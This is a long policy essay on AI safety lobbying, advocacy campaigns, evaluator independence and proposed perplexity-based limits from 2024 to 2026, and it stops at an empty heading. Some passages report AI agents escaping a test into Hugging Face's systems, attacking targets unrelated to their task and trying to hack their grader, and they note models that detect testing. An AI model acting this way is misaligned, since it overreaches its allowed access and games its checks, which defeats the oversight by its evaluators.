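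The charge of regulatory capture is also very hard to disprove. People who make it can treat a large company's support for a bill as evidence that the company wants a barrier to competitors, and its opposition as evidence that it has captured the legislators who then weaken the bill. Both can happen, but anyone who makes the charge should be able to say which clause helps the company and what the company would have done if the charge were false. Critics of SB 1047 in effect made such a prediction when they said the bill would entrench the largest companies, most of which then opposed it.

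It is sensible to be equally suspicious of a company whichever way it lobbies, and to look at what people said before they had money at stake. Amodei co-wrote a paper on accidents in AI systems in 2016, while at Google and years before Anthropic existed, which makes it less likely that he invented his concern to sell Claude. His company's interests may still influence his judgement about a particular clause.

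In 2023, Marc Andreessen described AI regulation as a case of bootleggers and Baptists. The next year his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), told Wiener that SB 1047 would hinder investment and put arbitrary obstacles in the way of a competitive industry.

### The subpoenas

Independent groups faced legal pressure in 2025. Musk was suing OpenAI to stop it from restructuring as a more conventional company, and Encode had filed a brief supporting that effort. In October, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home during dinner with a subpoena from OpenAI. OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies.

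Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding these groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. OpenAI had some reason to ask, since Musk was both a competitor and an opponent in court, and had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. Encode said Musk did not fund it.

But Calvin said that the subpoena also asked for Encode's communications about SB 53, a bill that Encode was sponsoring and that had no obvious connection to Musk's lawsuit. The Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project also supported the bill. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the affair "doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. Whatever OpenAI intended, a group with a handful of staff has to find a lawyer and search its messages, which may deter other small groups from sponsoring bills. If the point of speaking to governments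 is to give them advice independent of the companies, anything that makes independence harder matters, even when it is legal.

### The money

Companies also spent more on lobbying. Federal filings show that OpenAI's spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. In 2025 each spent roughly $3 million. These sums are small compared with the nearly $69 million that five of the largest technology companies spent in 2022. The filings do not show how much the companies spent on any particular bill.

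Much more money went into elections through super PACs, which can spend without limit if they do not coordinate with a candidate. In *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan (2026) describes two opposing networks. Leading the Future supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. It started in August 2025 with around $100 million. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the largest donors. Public First supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, which announced a $20 million gift in February 2026.

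Their biggest fight was over Bores, who ran for Congress in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary in June 2026, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He came second. The industry's network got the defeat it wanted, but the safety network had spent nearly twice as much, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result can easily be misread. Anthropic's money had also helped support Bores, although a year earlier its own co-founder had criticised a bill he wrote.

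In the November general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to Annie Andrews. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that the industry's groups had failed while the safety groups "won big", and that members of Congress would now fear the industry less. The first conclusion is better supported than the second. According to Stan, Democrats won so widely that most Republicans backed by either network lost, and Hashim thought that AI had decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures. A network that backs likely winners will look successful whether or not it changed any votes. But legislators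 respond to the threat of spending as well as to its effects, and that threat was less convincing after South Carolina.

### How the companies divided

By the end of 2026, the two best-known developers of frontier AI had spent more than two years on different sides. Anthropic leaned towards supporting SB 1047, supported SB 53, opposed the ten-year freeze and helped to fund candidates who wanted stronger rules. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, asked for a way around SB 53 and proposed federal pre-emption of state laws, while its president funded the opposing campaigns. Meta and Google also opposed SB 1047. "Industry" is therefore too broad a term for whoever might define AI risk for governments. An official who consulted both Anthropic and OpenAI would have heard real disagreement, although neither company wanted a state agency to decide what its safety plans should contain.

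In 2024, Kwon told Wiener that states should leave frontier models to Washington. By August 2026 OpenAI's position had changed, and it asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation, as Goryachev describes. In July it had disclosed that one of its unreleased models had escaped from a test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, now wanted mandatory national standards. According to Forkast, he called the approach "reverse federalism", meaning that the company would support state rules in the hope that they became the national ones.

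The incident gave OpenAI a sincere reason to change its mind, since the company had learned firsthand that testing a model before release could be dangerous. It also gave OpenAI a reason to act before someone else wrote the rule. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive had demanded mandatory disclosure of such attacks 18 days before OpenAI made its request.

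Companies' opposition to SB 1047 and the later narrowing of SB 53 fit regulatory capture through weak rules much better than capture through barriers to entry. Companies' support for disclosure laws is consistent with both sincerity and self-interest.

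## 2024 to 2026: what independent advocates achieved, and how independent they are

A legislator who wanted a state agency to decide what goes into a safety plan could not get arguments or bill text for it from Anthropic or OpenAI, so independent advocates had to supply both. The advocates had no bill to offer in 2023 but had written several by 2026. Little of what they proposed has passed, apart from SB 53, which Encode sponsored.

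### ControlAI's British campaign

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), began contacting British politicians in December 2024. About three staff did this work, starting with no contacts in Parliament. They briefed politicians one at a time and asked each to sign a public statement, which lgonza quotes in full in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. The signatories note that scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority, warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and ask for binding rules on the most powerful AI. By February 2026, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 lawmakers, and 112 had signed.

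One reader of ControlAI's announcement of this result was unimpressed because, by their count, only about 35 of the signatories were among the 650 members of the House of Commons. The others sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The reader then looked up what five of the 35 had said about AI. Ben Lake of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru had given a speech on superintelligence. The other four had said nothing about AI, or had talked about deepfakes, sexualised images or the effect of data centres on the climate. That same month, 33 MPs signed a motion about the harm chatbots might do to children and vulnerable adults, so the 35 signatures may show only that a fair number of MPs dislike AI.

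ControlAI replied that experts had told it politicians could not hear about extinction at all, and that the signatures proved those experts wrong. The signatures did prove that, but a politician can be willing to hear about a danger without making it a priority.

lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others. They belong to a group that works with ControlAI, which they disclosed, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. By 5 May 2026 ControlAI had 125 signatories, of whom 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses. Dividing each campaign's total by its length gives a rough comparison.

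| Campaign | Politicians per year | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, from 2024, on superintelligence | 94 | About 35 |
| Zero Hour, from 2020, for a climate and nature bill | 45 | 35 |
| People's Pledge, from 2011, for a referendum on the European Union | 87 | 87 |
| The Big Ask, from 2005, for a climate law | 118 | 118 |

ControlAI recruited politicians twice as fast as Zero Hour but MPs at the same rate. It also had a harder subject, because the other three campaigns began with causes voters already knew. The Big Ask achieved much more than collecting signatures, since Parliament passed the climate law three and a half years after the campaign began.

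Some of ControlAI's supporters have since gone further than signing. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In September he introduced a bill, written by ControlAI's staff, to ban the development of superintelligence in Britain. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) reports that Lake, the one MP in the reader's sample who had spoken about superintelligence, planned to call for binding rules in an October debate.

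The government did not support the bill, and bills of this kind very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). But *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government was exploring narrower measures against national-security risks. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

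Nobody can say how much of this ControlAI caused, because OpenAI's disclosure in July that a model had escaped from a test would have worried ministers even without a campaign. The proposals are easier to attribute, and they reached Parliament because people outside the companies wrote them. The companies' safety frameworks describe when a company will hold back its own model, whereas Sobel's amendment would give that decision to a minister and his bill would let no one make it.

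The method also seems to work outside Britain, at least for getting meetings. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Ishual (2026) describes running ControlAI's Canadian campaign alone and briefing more than 135 lawmakers since July 2025, about three in ten members of the Canadian Parliament. More than 40 now publicly support a similar statement.

### Whether respectable groups avoided the subject

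Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's approach, thinks the rest of the safety movement has spent a decade finding clever reasons not to tell people about extinction. Policy groups warned him that the subject was too extreme for politicians, and some advised him to work on current issues instead. In his experience, most lawmakers had never heard of superintelligence, and once they had, persuading them was the easiest part. He believes the silence gave the companies about a ten-year head start.

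ControlAI had once followed similar advice, campaigning on deepfakes before it could raise money for a long campaign on extinction. One critic called the deepfake campaign misleading and suspected that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it was misleading.

The best support for his claim comes from the head of a French AI safety think tank, who admitted in 2026 that almost all the think tanks whose staff discussed extinction freely with him obscured the subject in public. His own think tank had removed the page about risks from its website to look more like an institution, which he now considered a mistake. About ten organisations had also invited it to sign a joint submission to an international consultation. Most of them had supported a call for limits on dangerous AI, yet their text named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. They hoped officials would read the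 rest before anyone could object to a particular danger. After two weeks of indecision, the think tank refused to sign and sent its own submission.

He also searched the 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found that fewer than 1 percent explicitly mentioned existential risk. He searched for exact phrases, so he could have missed other wordings, and a reader found that about 7 percent raised some concern about losing control of AI. Most of the organisations probably had other priorities and weren't concealing concerns. Still, an official who read the submissions would have learned very little from civil society about the risk of extinction.

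Not all of Alfour's critics in the safety movement defend vagueness. The reader who counted the MPs disliked campaigns that exaggerate present harms to serve a hidden concern. But the reader thought gradual work, such as getting more support for Britain's AI Security Institute, improving tests and trying to catch models misbehaving, might still achieve more than demanding an immediate international ban. The reader noted that much of Lake's speech on superintelligence was about experiments by Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception. Without such experiments, a campaigner has to rely mainly on authority. Alfour said the evidence he used most was the May 2023 statement on extinction.

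The disagreement is largely about what a politician needs before acting. Information may be enough to persuade her to sign a general statement. But a law that stops companies from making a lot of money will meet organised opposition, and a legislator who has heard one briefing may not hold out against it. To do so, she needs to understand the argument well, and probably to have voters who care.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the movement usually worked behind closed doors and so left a vacuum that industry lobbyists and populist politicians filled. Alex McCoy, who organises left-wing supporters for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will respond to whichever organised groups turn up. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, prefers to rely on the credibility of experts. He fears that a popular movement would take up data centres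 and child safety and drop extinction. Either approach has a drawback for independent advice, since experts alone have few votes to offer and a broad coalition may want a different law.

### The Center for AI Policy

In Washington, the Center for AI Policy openly warned of catastrophe but did not ask for a ban. Four volunteers with no political experience started it in June 2023. By May 2025 it had ten staff and had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, according to its director, Jason Green-Lowe. In April 2024 the centre published a draft law, which Akash Wasil had not had at his meetings in 2023. A year later it revised the draft to rely more on private auditors, an approach it thought Republicans would prefer.

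Under the revised draft, developers of the most advanced models would have to hire outside auditors. A small government office would check the audits and could block a release if it found the audit inadequate. The office could recruit quickly and pay specialists closer to what companies pay. The draft also covered emergencies, liability for disasters, and reporting on large purchases of AI chips. Green-Lowe argued that without this reporting, a government that later decided to halt AI development would have no list of data centres to inspect. The centre wanted to give officials a veto over the tests and thresholds that California and New York leave to companies.

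Three congressional offices accepted the centre's edits to their bills, for example to give a safety office more power or protect officials' financial independence. Green-Lowe would not name the offices because that would break Washington's norms, so outsiders cannot check the claim. None of the three bills passed, though that Congress passed unusually few bills of any kind. The centre was also the only organisation listed as endorsing a bill to develop customer checks for companies that sell synthetic DNA. But Congress spent much of two years on two general reports about AI, and in them the words "existential" and "alignment" appeared only in two footnotes that dismissed the risk.

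Green-Lowe found that talk of banning superintelligence drew blank stares and quickly ended the meeting, while talk of audits led to further meetings with more senior staff. This seems to contradict ControlAI's experience, but its first statement asked for binding regulation and did not mention a ban. Opinion in Congress was also changing. In September 2026, 16 months after Green-Lowe described the blank stares, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the bill had little chance of passing.

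By then the centre had closed. It needed about $1.6 million a year, roughly half of what OpenAI or Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in 2025, and in May 2025 it had $150,000 left. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and several other funders had turned it down or not replied. Green-Lowe said none gave a specific criticism of the centre's work. Some thought other projects were more promising, and some no longer believed politics was an effective way to make AI safe.

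Green-Lowe argued that donors should move money from AI policy research to advocacy. In his view, the main problem was already clear: executives gain most of the profit from releasing a model early and bear little of the damage if it goes wrong. He thought a law might change that, but another paper would not. Some people thought it was too soon to know which laws would help. He answered that a developer who has to get a second opinion before releasing a billion-dollar model is less likely to make a terrible mistake than one who doesn't.

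A reader objected that advocacy had already backfired, because safety groups had worked with the Biden administration on its executive order and Republicans then opposed ideas on which they had been fairly neutral. Green-Lowe agreed that relying on one party was a mistake, but thought advocates should respond by finding supporters in both. The centre's record supports part of his case, since it shows that a small group could write a detailed law and get senior staff to read it. It doesn't show that more money would have got the law passed.

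### Where the "political will" figures come from

The head of the French think tank made a similar argument in the summer of 2026, writing that most of the world's leading policymakers had never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk and that this lack of political will now mattered more than any lack of ideas. People have repeated several of his figures, most of which came from other campaigners.

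| Figure | Origin | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| About 40 members of Congress have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control | A tracker by AIPN, an American advocacy group | Includes members who show only a basic awareness |
| 3.6 researchers for every advocate in American AI governance | Green-Lowe's estimate of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates | He ran an advocacy group that needed money |
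| Seven times as many senior European Commission meetings on AI for industry as for civil society in 2023 | Corporate Europe Observatory's count of 84 meetings against 12, with one more for academics | Covers civil-society groups of every kind, whatever they said about extinction |

Forty members are about 7 percent of Congress, up from a handful in early 2023. The essay also gives a doubling time of 5.5 months, which cannot be right for the whole period. The number doubled three times, from five members to 40, in more than three years, or about once a year on average. Only about three members had done much more than talk. The essay mentions Sanders, Hawley and Blumenthal, the last two of whom had questioned Altman in 2023 and later introduced a bill to require government tests for loss of control. The record does not show who persuaded them.

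The ratio of researchers to advocates depends on who counts as an advocate. A scientist who measures whether a model can deceive its testers and then explains the result to a senator is doing both research and advocacy. Having few advocates also matters less if research reaches officials by other means.

The figure for meetings is the most relevant to the worry about silence, and newer British figures resemble it. In official disclosures for the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025, lgonza and the co-author found that industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to one in AI meetings at the technology ministry. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while everyone outside the industry together had 28. The same records show at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and about one with ControlAI, though that comparison is unfair because it sets more than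 50 organisations against one.

The number of meetings is a poor measure of their effect, whoever attends. The French author cited experiments by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, in which ten-minute doorstep conversations with voters moved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. He concluded that one half-hour meeting with a minister's adviser would achieve almost nothing, and that officials need to hear the same point repeatedly from people who do not work together. By that standard, ControlAI's 150 briefings and the centre's 406 meetings show that both groups were active, but are weak evidence that they influenced officials.

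### Employees, scientists and a government contractor

Company staff know things that campaigners do not. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that companies had much private information about the dangers of their systems and only weak duties to share it with governments. Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report something illegal, but many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to let staff take concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body, and to accept public disclosure if that failed.

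The signatories had reason to be careful. Weeks earlier, journalists had revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements could cost departing employees their vested shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those terms. SB 53 later gave legal protection to some employees who report catastrophic risks.

By September 2026 some employees were willing to go much further under their own names. Cappelletti reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, supported the Sanders bill. Scholz, who said he was not speaking for his employer, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Both men depend on AI companies for their pay, so they are not independent in the usual sense. But they were asking Congress to forbid what their employers were trying to build,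 which seems unlikely to help them at work.

The International AI Safety Report is the most official of the independent channels. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley summit and chose Bengio to chair it. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025, and some 30 countries nominated members of an advisory panel. The writers controlled the content, and they reviewed the evidence on malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and wider social harms such as job losses. Ministers could read about both extinction and present harms in one document that no company had written.

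The report's mandate was to summarise science and leave policy to governments, so it lists threats and gives some evidence about tests but sets no thresholds or consequences. It also relied heavily on what companies had published about their models. Some campaigners also think it is too cautious. When Bengio announced a shorter update in October 2025, Connor Leahy, who campaigns against superintelligence, complained that it left out superintelligence, existential risk and loss of control.

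A third channel was a report that the US State Department commissioned in late 2022, around the time ChatGPT came out. Gladstone AI, a small company that trained government staff in AI, delivered *An Action Plan to Increase the Safety and Security of Advanced AI* in February 2024. Gladstone had spoken to more than 200 people, including employees of leading AI companies, some of whom privately doubted that their employers were being careful enough. The report describes two main dangers, the use of AI as a weapon and the loss of control over it. It recommends creating a new agency, legally limiting the computing power that developers can use without permission, and having Congress consider outlawing the publication of the most powerful models.

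The State Department did not adopt these views as its own, and Congress has not passed the main recommendations. But the contract shows that at least one part of the government was looking for outside advice on loss of control before the public warnings of 2023. This is some evidence against the belief that officials would not know about the danger unless advocates campaigned about it.

### What a national-security audience adds, and what it leaves out

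Gladstone was writing for people who plan for attacks that may never happen, and who are less likely than a commerce committee to dismiss a warning because it sounds extreme. They also know things that neither companies nor campaigners do. If a model gives instructions for making a nerve agent, a company chemist may be able to tell whether they are plausible, but a government scientist with access to classified work can tell whether they would solve the step that has defeated real weapons programmes. The state could therefore set a threshold for this kind of threat without relying on the company.

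ControlAI has described its subject in the same terms. Sobel's bill, as Pinsent Masons quotes it, covers AI that could seriously damage Britain's security by disabling or getting round "relevant human authorities". This presents a strange idea about machines as a familiar question for ministers, whether someone else could take control of the country. That may explain why a government that rejected the ban was still willing to consider national-security measures.

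But the definition leaves out many harms. It would not cover a model that obediently helped a government spy on its citizens, or one that rejected older job applicants, because neither would disable any authority. Even some catastrophic risks may be left out. Green-Lowe complained that a 2024 Senate bill from Mitt Romney and colleagues addressed the misuse of AI to make weapons of mass destruction but did nothing about AI that acts against human wishes. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that the British government was still struggling to agree on which risks its rules should address.

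The old fear of starting a race is also strongest with this audience. When Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in 2026, the head of the French think tank found that ministers' advisers became more interested in cyberattacks, but usually not in other AI risks. He also saw a strong push for Europe to have its own AI, while safety seemed to become less of a priority. Advocates who speak of national security need to explain why a country that wins the race may still lose control of the AI it has built.

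### Money, jobs and access

Many of the people who warn governments about AI companies have ties to those companies. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's main funders, was an early investor in Anthropic, as was Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to AI safety.

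Such a donor has a reason to prefer groups that don't try to slow the companies' growth. A reader of Green-Lowe's appeal suggested that the better a group is at slowing AI down, the more trouble it will have raising money. The same reader wasn't confident that this had hurt the Center for AI Policy, and pointed out that Tallinn had funded the centre despite his stake in Anthropic. Another reader, who worked in government relations, suggested instead that press coverage such as Politico's reports on fellowships had made federal policy work riskier for prominent donors. If so, people who accused advocates of serving rich funders may have helped cause a critic of the companies to lose its funding.

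Staff also move between the groups. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from companies that make frontier models. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the American government's testing institute. According to Transformer, Christiano is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. A person can therefore work for a developer, a tester, a funder and a regulator while staying in the same social circle.

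Outside testers also depend on companies for access, so they may fear not being invited back if they publish something embarrassing. Green-Lowe wrote that most outside evaluators saw only preview versions of models and often had to hurry. Researchers inside the companies may have better access but less freedom to publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff examined papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. A former OpenAI researcher said that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers.

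The movement also helped create the companies it now worries about. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was part of the reason people founded OpenAI, and former OpenAI staff worried about safety later founded Anthropic. Transformer reports that Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, compared this to people deeply worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies. Advocates worried about setting off a race between governments, but some entrepreneurs who heard their warnings started building AI themselves.

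People in the field have answers to much of this. Few people had studied the subject before 2022, so anyone who wanted to test a frontier model properly had to hire from a small pool, much of it inside the companies. Working closely with friends is also quick, which matters if superintelligence is a few years away. People who spoke to Transformer generally thought their colleagues handled conflicts in good faith. People who joined or founded AI companies often argue that less careful people would have built the same models anyway.

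Even a sincere person can avoid asking a question that would upset a friend or a funder. The ties can also lead people to overestimate the danger, which is the opposite of what critics of the companies expect. Researchers quoted by Transformer warned that a close-knit group that already believes in rogue AI may read too much into signs of scheming, as scientists once did with apes that seemed to use language. An advocate who takes no money from any company may still need donors to believe that the danger is great.

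### Questions a legislator could ask

No single test separates independent advisers from the rest, so a legislator has to find out what each one depends on. Six questions would reveal most of it:

1. Who pays you, and do your main donors own part of an AI company?
2. Have you or your close family worked for one, and do you hold shares in it or hope to work there again?
3. Which models have you examined, and could a company end your access or change what you publish?
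4. What have you recommended that your funders or the companies opposed?
5. Which danger worries you most, and does your written evidence mention it?
6. What result would convince you that a model is safe enough to release, and who could check it?

The third and sixth questions test knowledge as much as independence, and the witnesses who do worst on the first two often do well on them. A ControlAI campaigner could answer the fourth and fifth easily, but has probably never examined an unreleased model. A METR researcher may know exactly how a model behaved in a test, but relies on the developer for access. An OpenAI engineer may know more than either, but may also own shares in the company. A committee deciding how much help an AI model can give with a pathogen before it is too much could ask the researcher what the tests measure, the engineer what the company left out of its report, and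 the campaigner what should happen to a model that fails.

A legislature can also make testers more independent. If the law gave them a right to examine models before release, companies could no longer punish a critical report by withholding the next model. If public money or a levy on developers paid for the work, testers would not need to seek funding from the companies or from donors who invest in them. The Center for AI Policy's draft partly protected testers' access, since it would have let a government office block a release when an auditor had not seen enough.

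## Autumn 2026: companies ask for limits and propose how to measure them

In September 2026 Anthropic offered outside testers better access than any law required. The offer was part of a plan to slow down the whole industry, and by December OpenAI had proposed its own plan. Until then the companies had mostly reacted to legislators' bills, but now they were proposing both the limits and a way to measure them.

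### A resignation and two essays

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, spoke first. On 6 September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns until developers shared safety standards.

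Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and announced it on X. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he thought the two companies were too intent on beating each other, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He wrote that they were "gambling with our lives". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, observed that people had long been saying similar things. But Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day.

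Coxon's warning is hard to dismiss as advertising. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before his equity would have vested, and he told the reporter that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". But an official who read the post would have learned only that a well-informed person was frightened. She would still have needed someone to tell her which models to test and what result should stop a release.

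In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was his alarm at the July incident in which OpenAI's system got into Hugging Face's computers. As he described it, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

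His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

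Amodei disagreed with the people who had asked for a pause in 2023. He wrote that the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about alignment, so studying them would have been like doing human psychology on bacteria, and he asked what anyone would have done with the extra time. The pause letter had proposed using it to write shared safety protocols and have independent experts audit them. Much of his own plan is to arrange the same things three years later, when he thinks the danger may be months away.

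### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei compared the embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The comparison is helpful, but bank supervisors work for the state, whereas an evaluator such as METR would work inside Anthropic at Anthropic's invitation, on terms the two had agreed.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, shows how much those terms matter. METR had unusually good access and wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which was what Amodei was worried about. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published version. METR could state its broadest conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them.

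Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. This is a respectable reason, similar to Nick Bostrom's for not publishing methods. METR had also kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even so, METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to interpret it as a whole. Outside scientists who might have interpreted the evidence differently could not see it. A government evaluator with a legal right to the full version could have read it without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors.

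### How perplexity works

Amodei's plan needed a way to tell how fast AI was advancing, and on 22 November OpenAI suggested one. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

A language model reads text as tokens, which may be words or parts of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To measure perplexity, a tester takes a text the model did not train on and looks up the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Suppose the text is a line of code, "return total / count", and that it divides into four tokens.

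| Token that came next | Probability from a weaker model | Probability from a stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| return | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| total | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| / | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| count | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| All four, multiplied | 1/256 | 1/16 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 2 |
| Log-perplexity | 1.39 | 0.69 |

Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability per token, where the average is a geometric one. For the weaker model it is the fourth root of 256, or 4, which means that the model was on average as unsure as someone guessing among four equally likely tokens. The stronger model was as unsure as someone calling a coin toss. Researchers usually report the logarithm, which they also call the loss:

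$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to token *i*. A lower value is better. Good prediction is equivalent to good compression, because a likely text takes less space to store. With an ideal code, the line would take 4 bits to store using the stronger model and 8 using the weaker one.

OpenAI measures perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. The measurement therefore doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the developer rewards the model for good results, such as solving a science problem or writing a program that runs.

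### Why OpenAI proposed limits on it

Pachocki thought that surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression. If so, one number could serve as a warning of abilities that nobody had thought to test for. The safety frameworks that California and New York rely on are weak here, because a company that tests for help with pathogens and cyberattacks may miss a danger that isn't on its list. He expected further transformative abilities as models reached a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test, but he did not know what they would be. He also expected models at that level to be harder to audit, because they would more often detect that they were being tested.

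He therefore proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example was a successor to the monitors that now check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

OpenAI also published its own results for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, to calculate that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. At the old rate, a developer would take about 11 months to pass through the range that worried Pachocki. At the new rate, it would take about seven weeks, less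 time than a legislature usually needs to schedule a hearing and write a bill.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for publishing figures that would help its competitors and collected similar thanks from METR staff. One METR staff member thought perplexity was a much better basis for pacing than computing power, because a large part of the recent acceleration seemed to come from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on loss would catch efficiency gains that a limit on operations misses, at least when they happen in pretraining.

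On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that people should keep control of their future, and that this was a reason both to build AI and to limit how far it outgrows human ability. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They thought even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They proposed evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable.

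*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short comment on the statement, calls the statement a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is too harsh on Pachocki, who named a range of scores and gave an example of what developers should achieve before going beyond that range, but it is fairer to the statement by Altman and Brockman. A limit that moves when safeguards are "sufficient" depends entirely on who decides that they are, and for now the developers would decide.

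Brockman's signature is surprising. He had helped fund the industry's election campaign, and a former OpenAI policy adviser has recalled that in 2017 Brockman responded to a plan for cooperation between laboratories by asking how OpenAI could win. He may have changed his mind after OpenAI's frightening summer.

### Kaplan's reply

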